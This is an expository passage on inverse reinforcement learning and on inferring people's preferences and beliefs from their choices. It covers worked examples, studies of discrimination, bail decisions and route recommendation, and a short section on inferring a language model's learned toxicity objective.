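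Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine applied the same idea to people operating a machine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They gave users tasks with known goals and inferred from each user's actions how that user thought the controls worked. An assistant can use this to work out what a user was trying to do and carry it out correctly. The inferred beliefs can also help to infer the user's goals in later tasks, if the user's beliefs about the controls haven't changed.

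### Replacing many beliefs with one number

An agent's beliefs are easier to infer if the observer knows how the agent forms them. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski model people who would plan well if they didn't forget what they have seen. They test this in a T-shaped maze, where an object in the bottom room shows which arm is correct. The agent has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm.

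At each step, the agent loses each memory of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, a single memory survives five steps with a probability of only 8%. The agent knows that it is forgetful and plans accordingly:

| Chance of losing a memory at each step (θ) | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks at the object and goes straight to the right arm |
| 0.4 | Looks at the object more often before leaving |
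| 0.7 | Goes back to check when it has forgotten |
| 1 | Guesses without looking |

Zhu and colleagues' program infers θ by keeping a set of candidate values and simulating several possible memories for each. After every step, it gives more weight to the candidates that made the agent's action likely. In simulations, it estimated θ accurately from at most 100 steps. An assistant could use this estimate to decide whether to remind a person of what she saw or tell her where to go.

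This works because a single unknown number replaces a whole table of beliefs. But the program must also be given the reward, the rules of the maze, what the agent has seen and the way its memory fails. The simulated agents matched these assumptions exactly. If a person with a perfect memory went back because she was anxious or liked the room, the program would wrongly infer that she was forgetful.

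### Asking people what they believe

The most direct way to find out what people believe is to ask them. Charles Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) urges economists to collect people's own probabilities instead of assuming what they expect. If the woman in the restaurant example gives a probability of 0.8 that the restaurant is open, and σ is 1, then u is 2.386/0.8 = 2.98, and the observer doesn't need data from evenings with an announcement.

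Her answer has to be the belief she acts on. If she acts on a probability of 0.795 but says "about fifty-fifty" because she has never thought about it, the observer will conclude that u is 4.77 instead of 3.

Paying people for accurate answers makes them think harder but brings back Savage's problem, because the payment is a bet. Suppose the woman whose husband is paralysed reports a probability ρ that he will stay paralysed. A common scheme pays her 1 − (1 − ρ)² if he does and 1 − ρ² if he recovers. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she does best by reporting what she believes. If money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, and she believes the probability of paralysis is 25%, she does best by reporting 10%. Inferring her belief from her insurance decision gave the same wrong figure for the same reason.

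Surveys can also leave out the beliefs that matter most for planning. *Semi-Automated Construction of Decision-Theoretic Models of Human Behavior* (Pynadath, Rosoff and John, 2016) used a survey about an imaginary anthrax attack on Seattle. People watched five news videos set between a few hours and two years after the attack. After each one, they rated statements such as "I believe the anthrax attack poses a serious risk to me" from 1 to 5 and said whether they would leave the city. They also ranked objectives such as their own survival and financial stability.

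Pynadath and colleagues turned people's rankings of objectives into reward weights, giving 5 to the objective ranked first, 4 to the next and so on. The order of the weights comes from what people say, but the equal steps between them are an assumption. Someone who cares a hundred times more about surviving than about money gets the same weights as someone who ranks the objectives in the same order but finds the choice between those two difficult.

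The survey measured how dangerous people thought the situation was, but not what they thought their actions would achieve, such as how much antibiotics would reduce the danger. The decision to leave depends on these believed transitions. Pynadath and colleagues therefore asked experts to suggest which actions might affect which outcomes, and searched for the believed transitions that best matched people's answers. The stated beliefs made the problem smaller, but the researchers still had to infer the believed transitions from choices.

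### Changing what a person knows

An experimenter who can't trust stated beliefs can give people information and watch how their behaviour changes. For example, the patient's reaction to the trial report that put the medicine's chance of success at 0.1 would show whether she had been hopeful or sceptical.

A different reaction to the report would identify a different explanation. Suppose she takes the medicine on 80% of days before reading the report and on 40% afterwards. If the reward for skipping a dose (−1.61) and the value of being cured (10) are known, these two frequencies determine her reward for taking the medicine (−3.90) and the probability she assigned, before reading the report, to the medicine working (0.41).

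This calculation assumes that she fully accepts the report. If she instead gives the report a weight of 80% and her old belief a weight of 20%, the same frequencies imply an old belief of 0.63 and a reward of −5.91. A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by asking her afterwards what she believes, though this again relies on stated beliefs.

The information must also leave everything else unchanged. A report that describes side effects may make the medicine more unpleasant to take, and one that a worried doctor delivers in person may make the patient think harder about the decision, which would lower the temperature. Giving a similar patient an equally long report that omits the medicine's success rate would show how much of the reaction comes from these other changes.

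### Choices with known odds

Instead of removing uncertainty, an experimenter can set it to different known levels. Suppose the restaurant is now certain to be open but allocates its last table by lottery, and the woman knows her chance p of getting it. If she loses, the evening is worth 0 to her. With u = 3 and σ = 1, she behaves as follows:

| Known chance of a table (p) | How often she chooses the restaurant | Log odds |
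|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.0 |

The log odds are (pu − 1)/σ, which is linear in p, with slope u/σ and intercept −1/σ. Two values of p are enough to calculate u and σ, and the others can be used to test the model.

Known odds help even more if the person makes no errors. When p is 1, her choices show only whether u is above 1. But if she picks the café when p is 0.3 and the restaurant when p is 0.35, then u must be between 2.86 and 3.33. Similarly, Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell argue in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that uncertain decisions can reveal preferences that decisions with certain outcomes do not.

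The lottery also gives a way to measure q with fewer assumptions. On ordinary evenings, when nobody tells her the odds, she goes to the restaurant 80% of the time. She goes equally often when the known chance is about 0.795, so her belief is about 0.795. The observer doesn't need to know u or σ, or even assume softmax choice, as long as she chooses the restaurant more often when the chance is higher and treats her own estimate like a known chance.

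Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. If she does, she may believe that the restaurant is open with probability 0.85 and still behave as though the chance were 0.795. People may also misjudge the odds they are given. If she treats every chance below 1 as a tenth smaller than it is, her log odds at those chances still lie on a straight line, but the slope gives an estimate of 2.7 for u. Adding the evenings with p = 1 would expose the mistake, because her log odds there would be above the line.

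The remedies can be combined, and most designs need more than one:

| Remedy | What it pins down | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two options of known worth | The temperature | The temperature is the same in other choices |
| Several environments or discount factors | The reward, up to a constant | The agent knows each environment, its tastes and temperature don't change, and the environments differ enough |
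| Active choice of environments | The same, from fewer demonstrations | The observer can set the environment and knows the temperature |
| An action of known reward in every state | The value of each state | The reward really is known in every state |
| Known rewards for all outcomes and actions | The value that the agent expects to follow each action | The agent has no other motives |
| A model of how beliefs arise | A single number, such as a rate of forgetting | Beliefs go wrong only in the way the model describes |
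| Stated beliefs | The beliefs that the questions cover | People act on the beliefs they report |
| New information | The reward and the earlier belief | The person accepts the information, and it changes nothing else |
| Choices with known odds | Utility, temperature and, by comparison, belief | The person takes the odds at face value and treats her own estimates in the same way |

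## What can be learned from real human data

In most of the examples so far, the observer knew exactly how often the agent took each action. Real data consist of a limited number of choices by people who differ from one another and often know things the observer doesn't. So utilities can be hard to estimate even when they are identifiable in theory.

### Gaps in real data

Many actions are rare. If someone takes an action on 1% of her visits to a state, there is a 37% chance that she never takes it in 100 visits. The inversion formula uses the logarithm of the action's frequency, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count. With four actions and σ = 1, adding 1 gives the unseen action a log frequency of −4.6, and adding 0.01 gives −9.2. This difference carries over into the inferred reward, although it comes only from the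 analyst's choice of number.

States that nobody visits are a bigger problem. A woman who never drives over a mountain pass may be afraid of heights, or she may think the pass is closed. She makes no choices on the pass itself that could help an observer decide between these explanations.

Data on many people often contain only one choice from each. Suppose 80 out of 100 people go to the restaurant one evening. Each of them may follow the softmax rule and have had an 80% chance of going, or 80 of them may always go and 20 may never go. Data from a second evening would distinguish these explanations, because about 68% of people would repeat their choice in the first case and all of them would in the second.

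Observers may also not know which options a person considered. Tran and colleagues point out that a road network contains an enormous number of possible routes, and that the analyst doesn't see which ones a traveller considered. If a driver doesn't take the bypass, the analyst can't tell from that choice alone whether the driver dislikes it or has never heard of it.

### Weak identification

A quantity is weakly identified if explanations that disagree about it predict different behaviour, but the available data barely separate them. In the restaurant example, suppose the observer knows that σ is 1 and has seen the woman go to the restaurant on 80 of 100 ordinary evenings. On 10 other evenings, the restaurant announced that it was open, and she went on 9 of them. In theory, the two kinds of evening together identify both her utility u and her belief q.

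For each value of u, we can find the q that fits best and work out how probable the pair makes the data:

| Utility u | Best-fitting belief q | How many times less probable the data are than under the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 1 (the best fit) |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 6.1 |

The 95% confidence interval for u runs from about 2.0 to 6.1. If the observer adds 9,900 ordinary evenings with the same proportions, the lower end rises to 2.3 but the upper end stays at 6.1, because only the announced evenings can distinguish a high utility from a low belief. More announced evenings would solve the problem, but the observer may not be able to get them.

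### Route recommendations in Google Maps

A weakly identified or even unidentifiable reward can still be useful. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL. The reward covers trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%.

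Recommending routes does not require knowing that this reward is the only one that fits. For example, reward shaping without discounting (γ = 1) can add 5 to the reward of every road into a certain town and subtract 5 from the reward of every road out of it. A route that passes through the town gains 5 and loses 5, and all routes that end there gain the same amount. The ranking of routes between any two places therefore stays the same, and so do the recommendations.

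Another ambiguity comes from the roads. If scenic roads are nearly always hilly, we can't tell from the trips whether drivers love scenery and hate hills or are mildly fond of both. This hardly matters for predicting which existing roads they will choose, but it would matter to a planner who wants to know how many people would use a flat scenic road. Tran and colleagues find that transport research still has limited evidence on actual interventions and on applying a model to a different network.

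The drivers' false beliefs also end up in the reward, so the model will recommend a road less often if many drivers wrongly think it is dangerous.

### Learning the bias together with the reward

If we don't know which biases people have, we could try to learn them from data too. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well it works with a few modest assumptions.

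Two methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments and that the rule she follows is fairly simple. These assumptions don't rule out that she pursues the opposite of what she wants, so each method adds another. In the first, the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks and can learn her biases from those. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal.

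The tests used simulated people whose true rewards the researchers knew. These simulated people moved around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven of the squares. Some planned perfectly, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a version with softmax noise.

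A neural network learned how the simulated people planned, and the program then looked for rewards that would make the network reproduce their behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum:

| What the method assumed about planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
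| People follow the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Unknown bias, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown bias, with known rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown bias, with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias therefore did 7 to 10 percentage points better than assuming softmax. In the last row, where the network's starting point did not favour good planning, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

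Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network planned only approximately. For a perfect planner, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while their two methods scored about 87%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning biases. But their full results are a little more favourable to learning, because the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% over all the simulated people. Its advantage therefore depends on which person it is applied to.

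The scores are also a lenient measure of whether the method found the true reward. A perfect planner that knows which square is best can score well by walking there and staying, even if the inferred values of the other squares are wrong. The first assumption may well fail for real people, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because the same person can have different biases in different tasks.

### Discrimination from dislike or from mistaken beliefs

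Employers who treat equally qualified applicants differently may dislike one group or expect its members to be less productive. Economists call these taste-based and statistical discrimination, and they usually assume that employers' expectations in the second case are correct. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens when those expectations are wrong.

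In their model, an employer sees an applicant's test score, which measures productivity with some error, and combines it with the average productivity she expects of the applicant's group. She hires the applicant if the resulting estimate reaches a minimum u. If she dislikes a group, she sets a higher u for it. The lowest score at which she hires someone is

s = u + k(u − m)

where m is the average she expects and k is the weight of that expectation relative to the test. In one of their examples k is 0.25. For men, u is 6 and m is 5, so the employer hires men who score at least 6.25. She hires women only if they score at least 6.75, and here are three possible reasons:

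| Average she expects of women (m) | Minimum she sets for women (u) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | Dislike |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | Some dislike and a lower expectation |
| 3 | 6.0 | A lower expectation |

Bohren and colleagues call a set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. If the true average for women is 4.5, a researcher who assumes that employers have correct beliefs will choose the second row in every case. The researcher will then understate the first employer's dislike and attribute to the third a dislike she doesn't have.

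This assumption is common. Bohren and colleagues found 105 papers in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 that tested for discrimination. Sixty-five of them discussed whether the discrimination came from tastes or beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

In an experiment to show how to tell the difference, 589 people from the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw profiles of 20 workers, with details such as age, gender, nationality and favourite film, and offered each worker a wage. A random draw set the actual wage, and the employer hired the worker if the offer was above it. The employer received one cent for each correct answer the worker had given. An employer who cares only about her own pay therefore does best to offer a wage of one cent for each correct answer she expects from the worker.

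The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men. Americans had scored as well as Indians. Women had scored lower than men, but the gap in offers was smaller than the gap in scores. If we assume the employers' beliefs were correct, we have to conclude that they disliked both Americans and men.

But the researchers had asked the employers what they expected. The employers thought Americans would do much worse than Indians, and women only slightly worse than men. These mistakes accounted for most of the apparent dislike of Americans. If anything, the remaining preference went against Indians.

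People may hold a false belief because they dislike a group, so the researchers also told the employers how well each group had actually done and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The offers moved significantly in the direction expected if the employers were correcting their beliefs. This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs caused at least part of the discrimination. Unchanged offers would have been harder to interpret, because an employer who doesn't trust the figures would ignore them even if she disliked nobody.

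A researcher who can't ask employers about their beliefs can instead vary how much they know about each applicant. Suppose an employer hires women who score at least 7.3 on one test, or who average at least 6.75 on two tests of the same kind. The second test halves k, the weight she gives her expectation m relative to the test results. Since this lowers the required score by 0.55, her expectation must have added 1.1 to the score she required on one test, so her minimum u is 7.3 − 1.1 = 6.2. The researcher learns her minimum but not her beliefs, because several combinations of k and m give k(u − m) = 1.1.

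### Bail decisions and accurate beliefs

One can also test whether someone's beliefs are accurate without estimating her utilities. Ashesh Rambachan does this for judges in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) by asking whether any utility function could explain their bail decisions if they predicted defendants' behaviour correctly.

Suppose a judge weighs the harm of misconduct by a released defendant against the harm of detention, and neither harm depends on the defendant's age. If her predictions are accurate, she will release people below some level of risk and detain those above it. Suppose also that 40% of the young defendants she releases commit misconduct, while only 25% of the older defendants she detains would have done so if released. No single threshold can explain both figures, because releasing all of those young defendants requires a threshold of at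 least 40%, and detaining all of those older defendants requires one of at most 25%.

But if the judge may care about age itself, she can have a different threshold for each age group, and these figures no longer prove a mistake. The test therefore depends on an assumption about which characteristics don't affect her utility. It also needs an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observes. Comparisons with more lenient judges can put limits on that estimate if the courts assign similar cases to both.

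Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes. As in the study of tennis serves, the conclusion that beliefs are wrong is only as credible as the assumed restriction on what people want.

### Preferences and beliefs in a negotiation game

Someone who makes a generous offer may care about the other person or fear that a meaner offer will be refused. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, tried to tell these motives apart. Their 69 subjects played a board game in which players need chips of the right colours to reach a goal. A proposer offers to exchange chips with a responder, who can accept, refuse or take a rival proposer's offer.

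In Ficici and Pfeffer's model, an offer's value to the proposer is the utility of the exchange multiplied by the probability that the responder will accept it. Proposers choose among offers by the softmax rule. Ficici and Pfeffer prove that both preferences and beliefs can be identified for each type of proposer. Some offers would be so attractive that the responder would surely accept them, so choices among these depend only on the proposer's preferences. Once those preferences are known, choices among less attractive offers show what the proposer thinks the responder will accept.

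The proof covers all conceivable offers, whereas the actual data consisted of 536 proposals, each chosen from roughly 40 to 400 possibilities. Ficici and Pfeffer compared several versions of the model on data that they hadn't used for fitting. Their results imply these typical probabilities (geometric means) for the offers that people made:

| What the model assumes about the proposer | Typical probability of the actual offer |
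|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.67% |
| Thinks responders have the same preferences as the proposer | 1.11% |
| Doesn't think about the responder | 1.20% |
| Has correct beliefs about responders | 1.68% |
| May have incorrect beliefs, estimated from the data | 1.71% |

The data clearly count against the idea that people expect others to be like themselves, but they barely distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones. The last model does better by about 2% per offer, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.07.

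The beliefs themselves differed widely. In the model of actual responders, 67% were of the first type and 33% of the second. In a representative run, about three quarters of proposers believed the two types were almost equally common, and the rest believed 97% of responders were of the first type. When such different beliefs fit almost equally well, they are weakly identified.

The fitting procedure may have hidden some of this uncertainty. To save time, Ficici and Pfeffer started the search for the proposers' beliefs from the correct ones. If many beliefs fit about equally well, such a search tends to stop near its starting point. They also mention that a proposer may make a generous offer just to avoid the risk of refusal, a third motive that their model doesn't include.

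### When more data make a wrong model more confident

Weak identification produces wide intervals, so the analyst can at least see that the estimate is uncertain, but a misspecified model can produce narrow intervals around the wrong answer. Suppose the woman thinks the restaurant is open with probability 0.8 and values it at 2.98, while the analyst assumes she is certain it is open. After 50 evenings, 40 of them at the restaurant, the analyst's 95% interval for u is 1.7 to 3.1, which includes the true value. After 10,000 evenings with the same proportions, the interval is 2.34 to 2.44, which excludes it.

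Shah and colleagues cite Steinhardt and Evans's 2017 essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning for the point that a wrong assumption about someone's biases can make the results arbitrarily bad. In the essay, a woman mistakenly walks to a closed café. If she makes the same mistake at other cafés, an observer who thinks she knew they were closed will become more confident that she likes walking.

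More detailed data can have the same effect. A phone that records its position every ten seconds turns a ten-minute walk into 60 observations. If the woman decided where to go before she left, they all reflect one decision. An analyst whose model treats every step as a new choice with independent noise may count that decision 60 times and report an error margin nearly eight times too small.

### Inferring the objectives of language models

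IRL can also be applied to the outputs of AI systems. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Alignment Auditor* to infer the objective a language model has learned. Because several rewards can fit the same outputs, they report a posterior over rewards instead of a single estimate and use the posterior's width to measure how ambiguous the reward is.

They first trained language models to avoid toxic text, using the score of a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. For each prompt, they paired a trained model's continuation with one from the same model before training. They assumed that the trained model preferred its own continuation according to the softmax rule, with a fixed temperature and a reward equal to a weighted sum of features of the text. (The trained model never actually chose between the two continuations, so this is an assumption about how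 to interpret its outputs.)

Bou and colleagues estimated the weights in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's width by its log-determinant, which for their method is the sum of the log variances of all the weights. For one model with a billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after a single round and −897 after five sequential rounds. The reward picked out the trained model's continuation about equally often, 76% of the time after one round and 75% after five. Bou and colleagues take the narrower posterior as evidence that the sequential method reduced non-identifiability.

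There is reason to doubt this, because a sum can fall a long way while some of its terms don't change. If there are 2,048 features, halving the variances of half the weights lowers the sum by 710, slightly more than the reported fall, and leaves the other 1,024 weights as uncertain as before.

Their method also approximates the posterior by treating the weights as independent, which can hide the trade-offs that cause ambiguity. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, but their difference only with a standard deviation of 10. Each weight then has a standard deviation of about 5, but the best approximation with independent weights gives about 0.1.

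Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so the difference between −196 and −897 must come either from the approximation or from using more data.

Bou and colleagues got better evidence by retraining the original model with the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The later rewards were therefore good enough for reducing toxicity in these models, though other rewards could have led to the same improvement.

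Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that they tested only small and medium-sized models. There would also be no true reward for comparison if a model's training objective were unknown.

### Checks that an analyst can run

**Recovering known parameters.** An analyst can simulate choices from an agent with known utilities and beliefs, fit the model to those choices and see whether the estimates match. Suppose the analyst does this for the woman with u = 3 and σ = 1, with ten announced evenings in each simulated dataset. In 28% of the datasets, she goes to the restaurant on all ten announced evenings. In those datasets, the best fit is an infinitely good restaurant that she almost never expects to be open on ordinary evenings. The analyst thus learns, before collecting any real data, that ten announced evenings are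 too few.

The check can't detect a wrong agent model, because the simulated agent follows the model exactly. The analyst can also simulate agents with other biases and fit the original model to their behaviour, but this covers only biases the analyst has thought of.

To make a **likelihood profile**, the analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values and refits the others each time, as in the table of u and q. A flat profile means that the parameter is not identifiable, and a shallow one means that it is only weakly identified.

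A profile can't show trade-offs with anything the analyst has held constant. In the table, σ was fixed at 1, and the data made a u of 10 very improbable. If σ can vary too, a u of 10 fits perfectly, with σ = 4.1 and q = 0.67. Every other u above 1 also fits perfectly, so the profile is flat above that value.

**Different priors.** The analyst can rerun the inference with other priors, like the three compared earlier for u. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example where what someone should do depends on the prior. One person offers another, the responder, a share of some money, which she can refuse. She refuses any share below 20%, which may be because she resents unfair offers or because she wants a reputation for refusing them. Suppose that in a final round, where reputation no longer matters, she would refuse shares below 15% if she resents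 unfair offers, but only those below 5% if she was building a reputation.

Someone who thinks that reputation is the reason with probability p can offer slightly more than 15% and be sure to keep about 85%, or offer slightly more than 5% and keep about 95% with probability p and nothing otherwise. The lower offer is better on average if p is above 0.89. Watching earlier rounds doesn't move p from his prior, because both explanations fit those rounds equally well. If his prior is 0.9 and resentment is the true reason, he will make the lower offer and get nothing.

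Trying other priors would show how much the answer depends on p, but not which value of p is right. It also wouldn't reveal an assumption that all the priors share. If every prior gives zero probability to some explanation, the answer may hardly vary between priors and still be wrong.

According to Tran and colleagues, new data from the same environment can test how well a method predicts, but testing whether it has found the true utilities requires interventions or data with known parameters. The analyst should therefore write down a prediction for a changed environment before seeing what people do there.

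Not every change provides a useful test. For the woman who divides her time between home and the gym, a bonus for each trip can test the agent model but can't distinguish between the three sets of rewards, whereas closing the gym can. If a prediction fails, the analyst still has to find out whether the utilities, the beliefs or the noise level were wrong.

**Reporting every explanation that fits.** The analyst can report the whole set of explanations instead of choosing one. For the ordinary evenings at the restaurant, if we assume only that σ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and q is between 0.6 and 1, then u can be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.1. Every value in this wide range means that the woman prefers an open restaurant to the café, so the range is enough for a friend who only needs to know that.

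Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several people who pursue the same reward imperfectly. The analyst states how far each person may fall short of the best possible result, and the method keeps all rewards consistent with these limits. Adding another person never enlarges the set of rewards, and Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new person does things that nobody else did and her stated limit is low enough.

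If the stated limits are too strict, however, the set may exclude the true reward. Even badly wrong limits never leave the set empty, which would alert the analyst, because a constant reward fits any behaviour and so always stays in the set. Kim and colleagues suggest ways to avoid choosing such an uninformative reward, but the analyst still has to justify the limits with evidence from outside the demonstrations.
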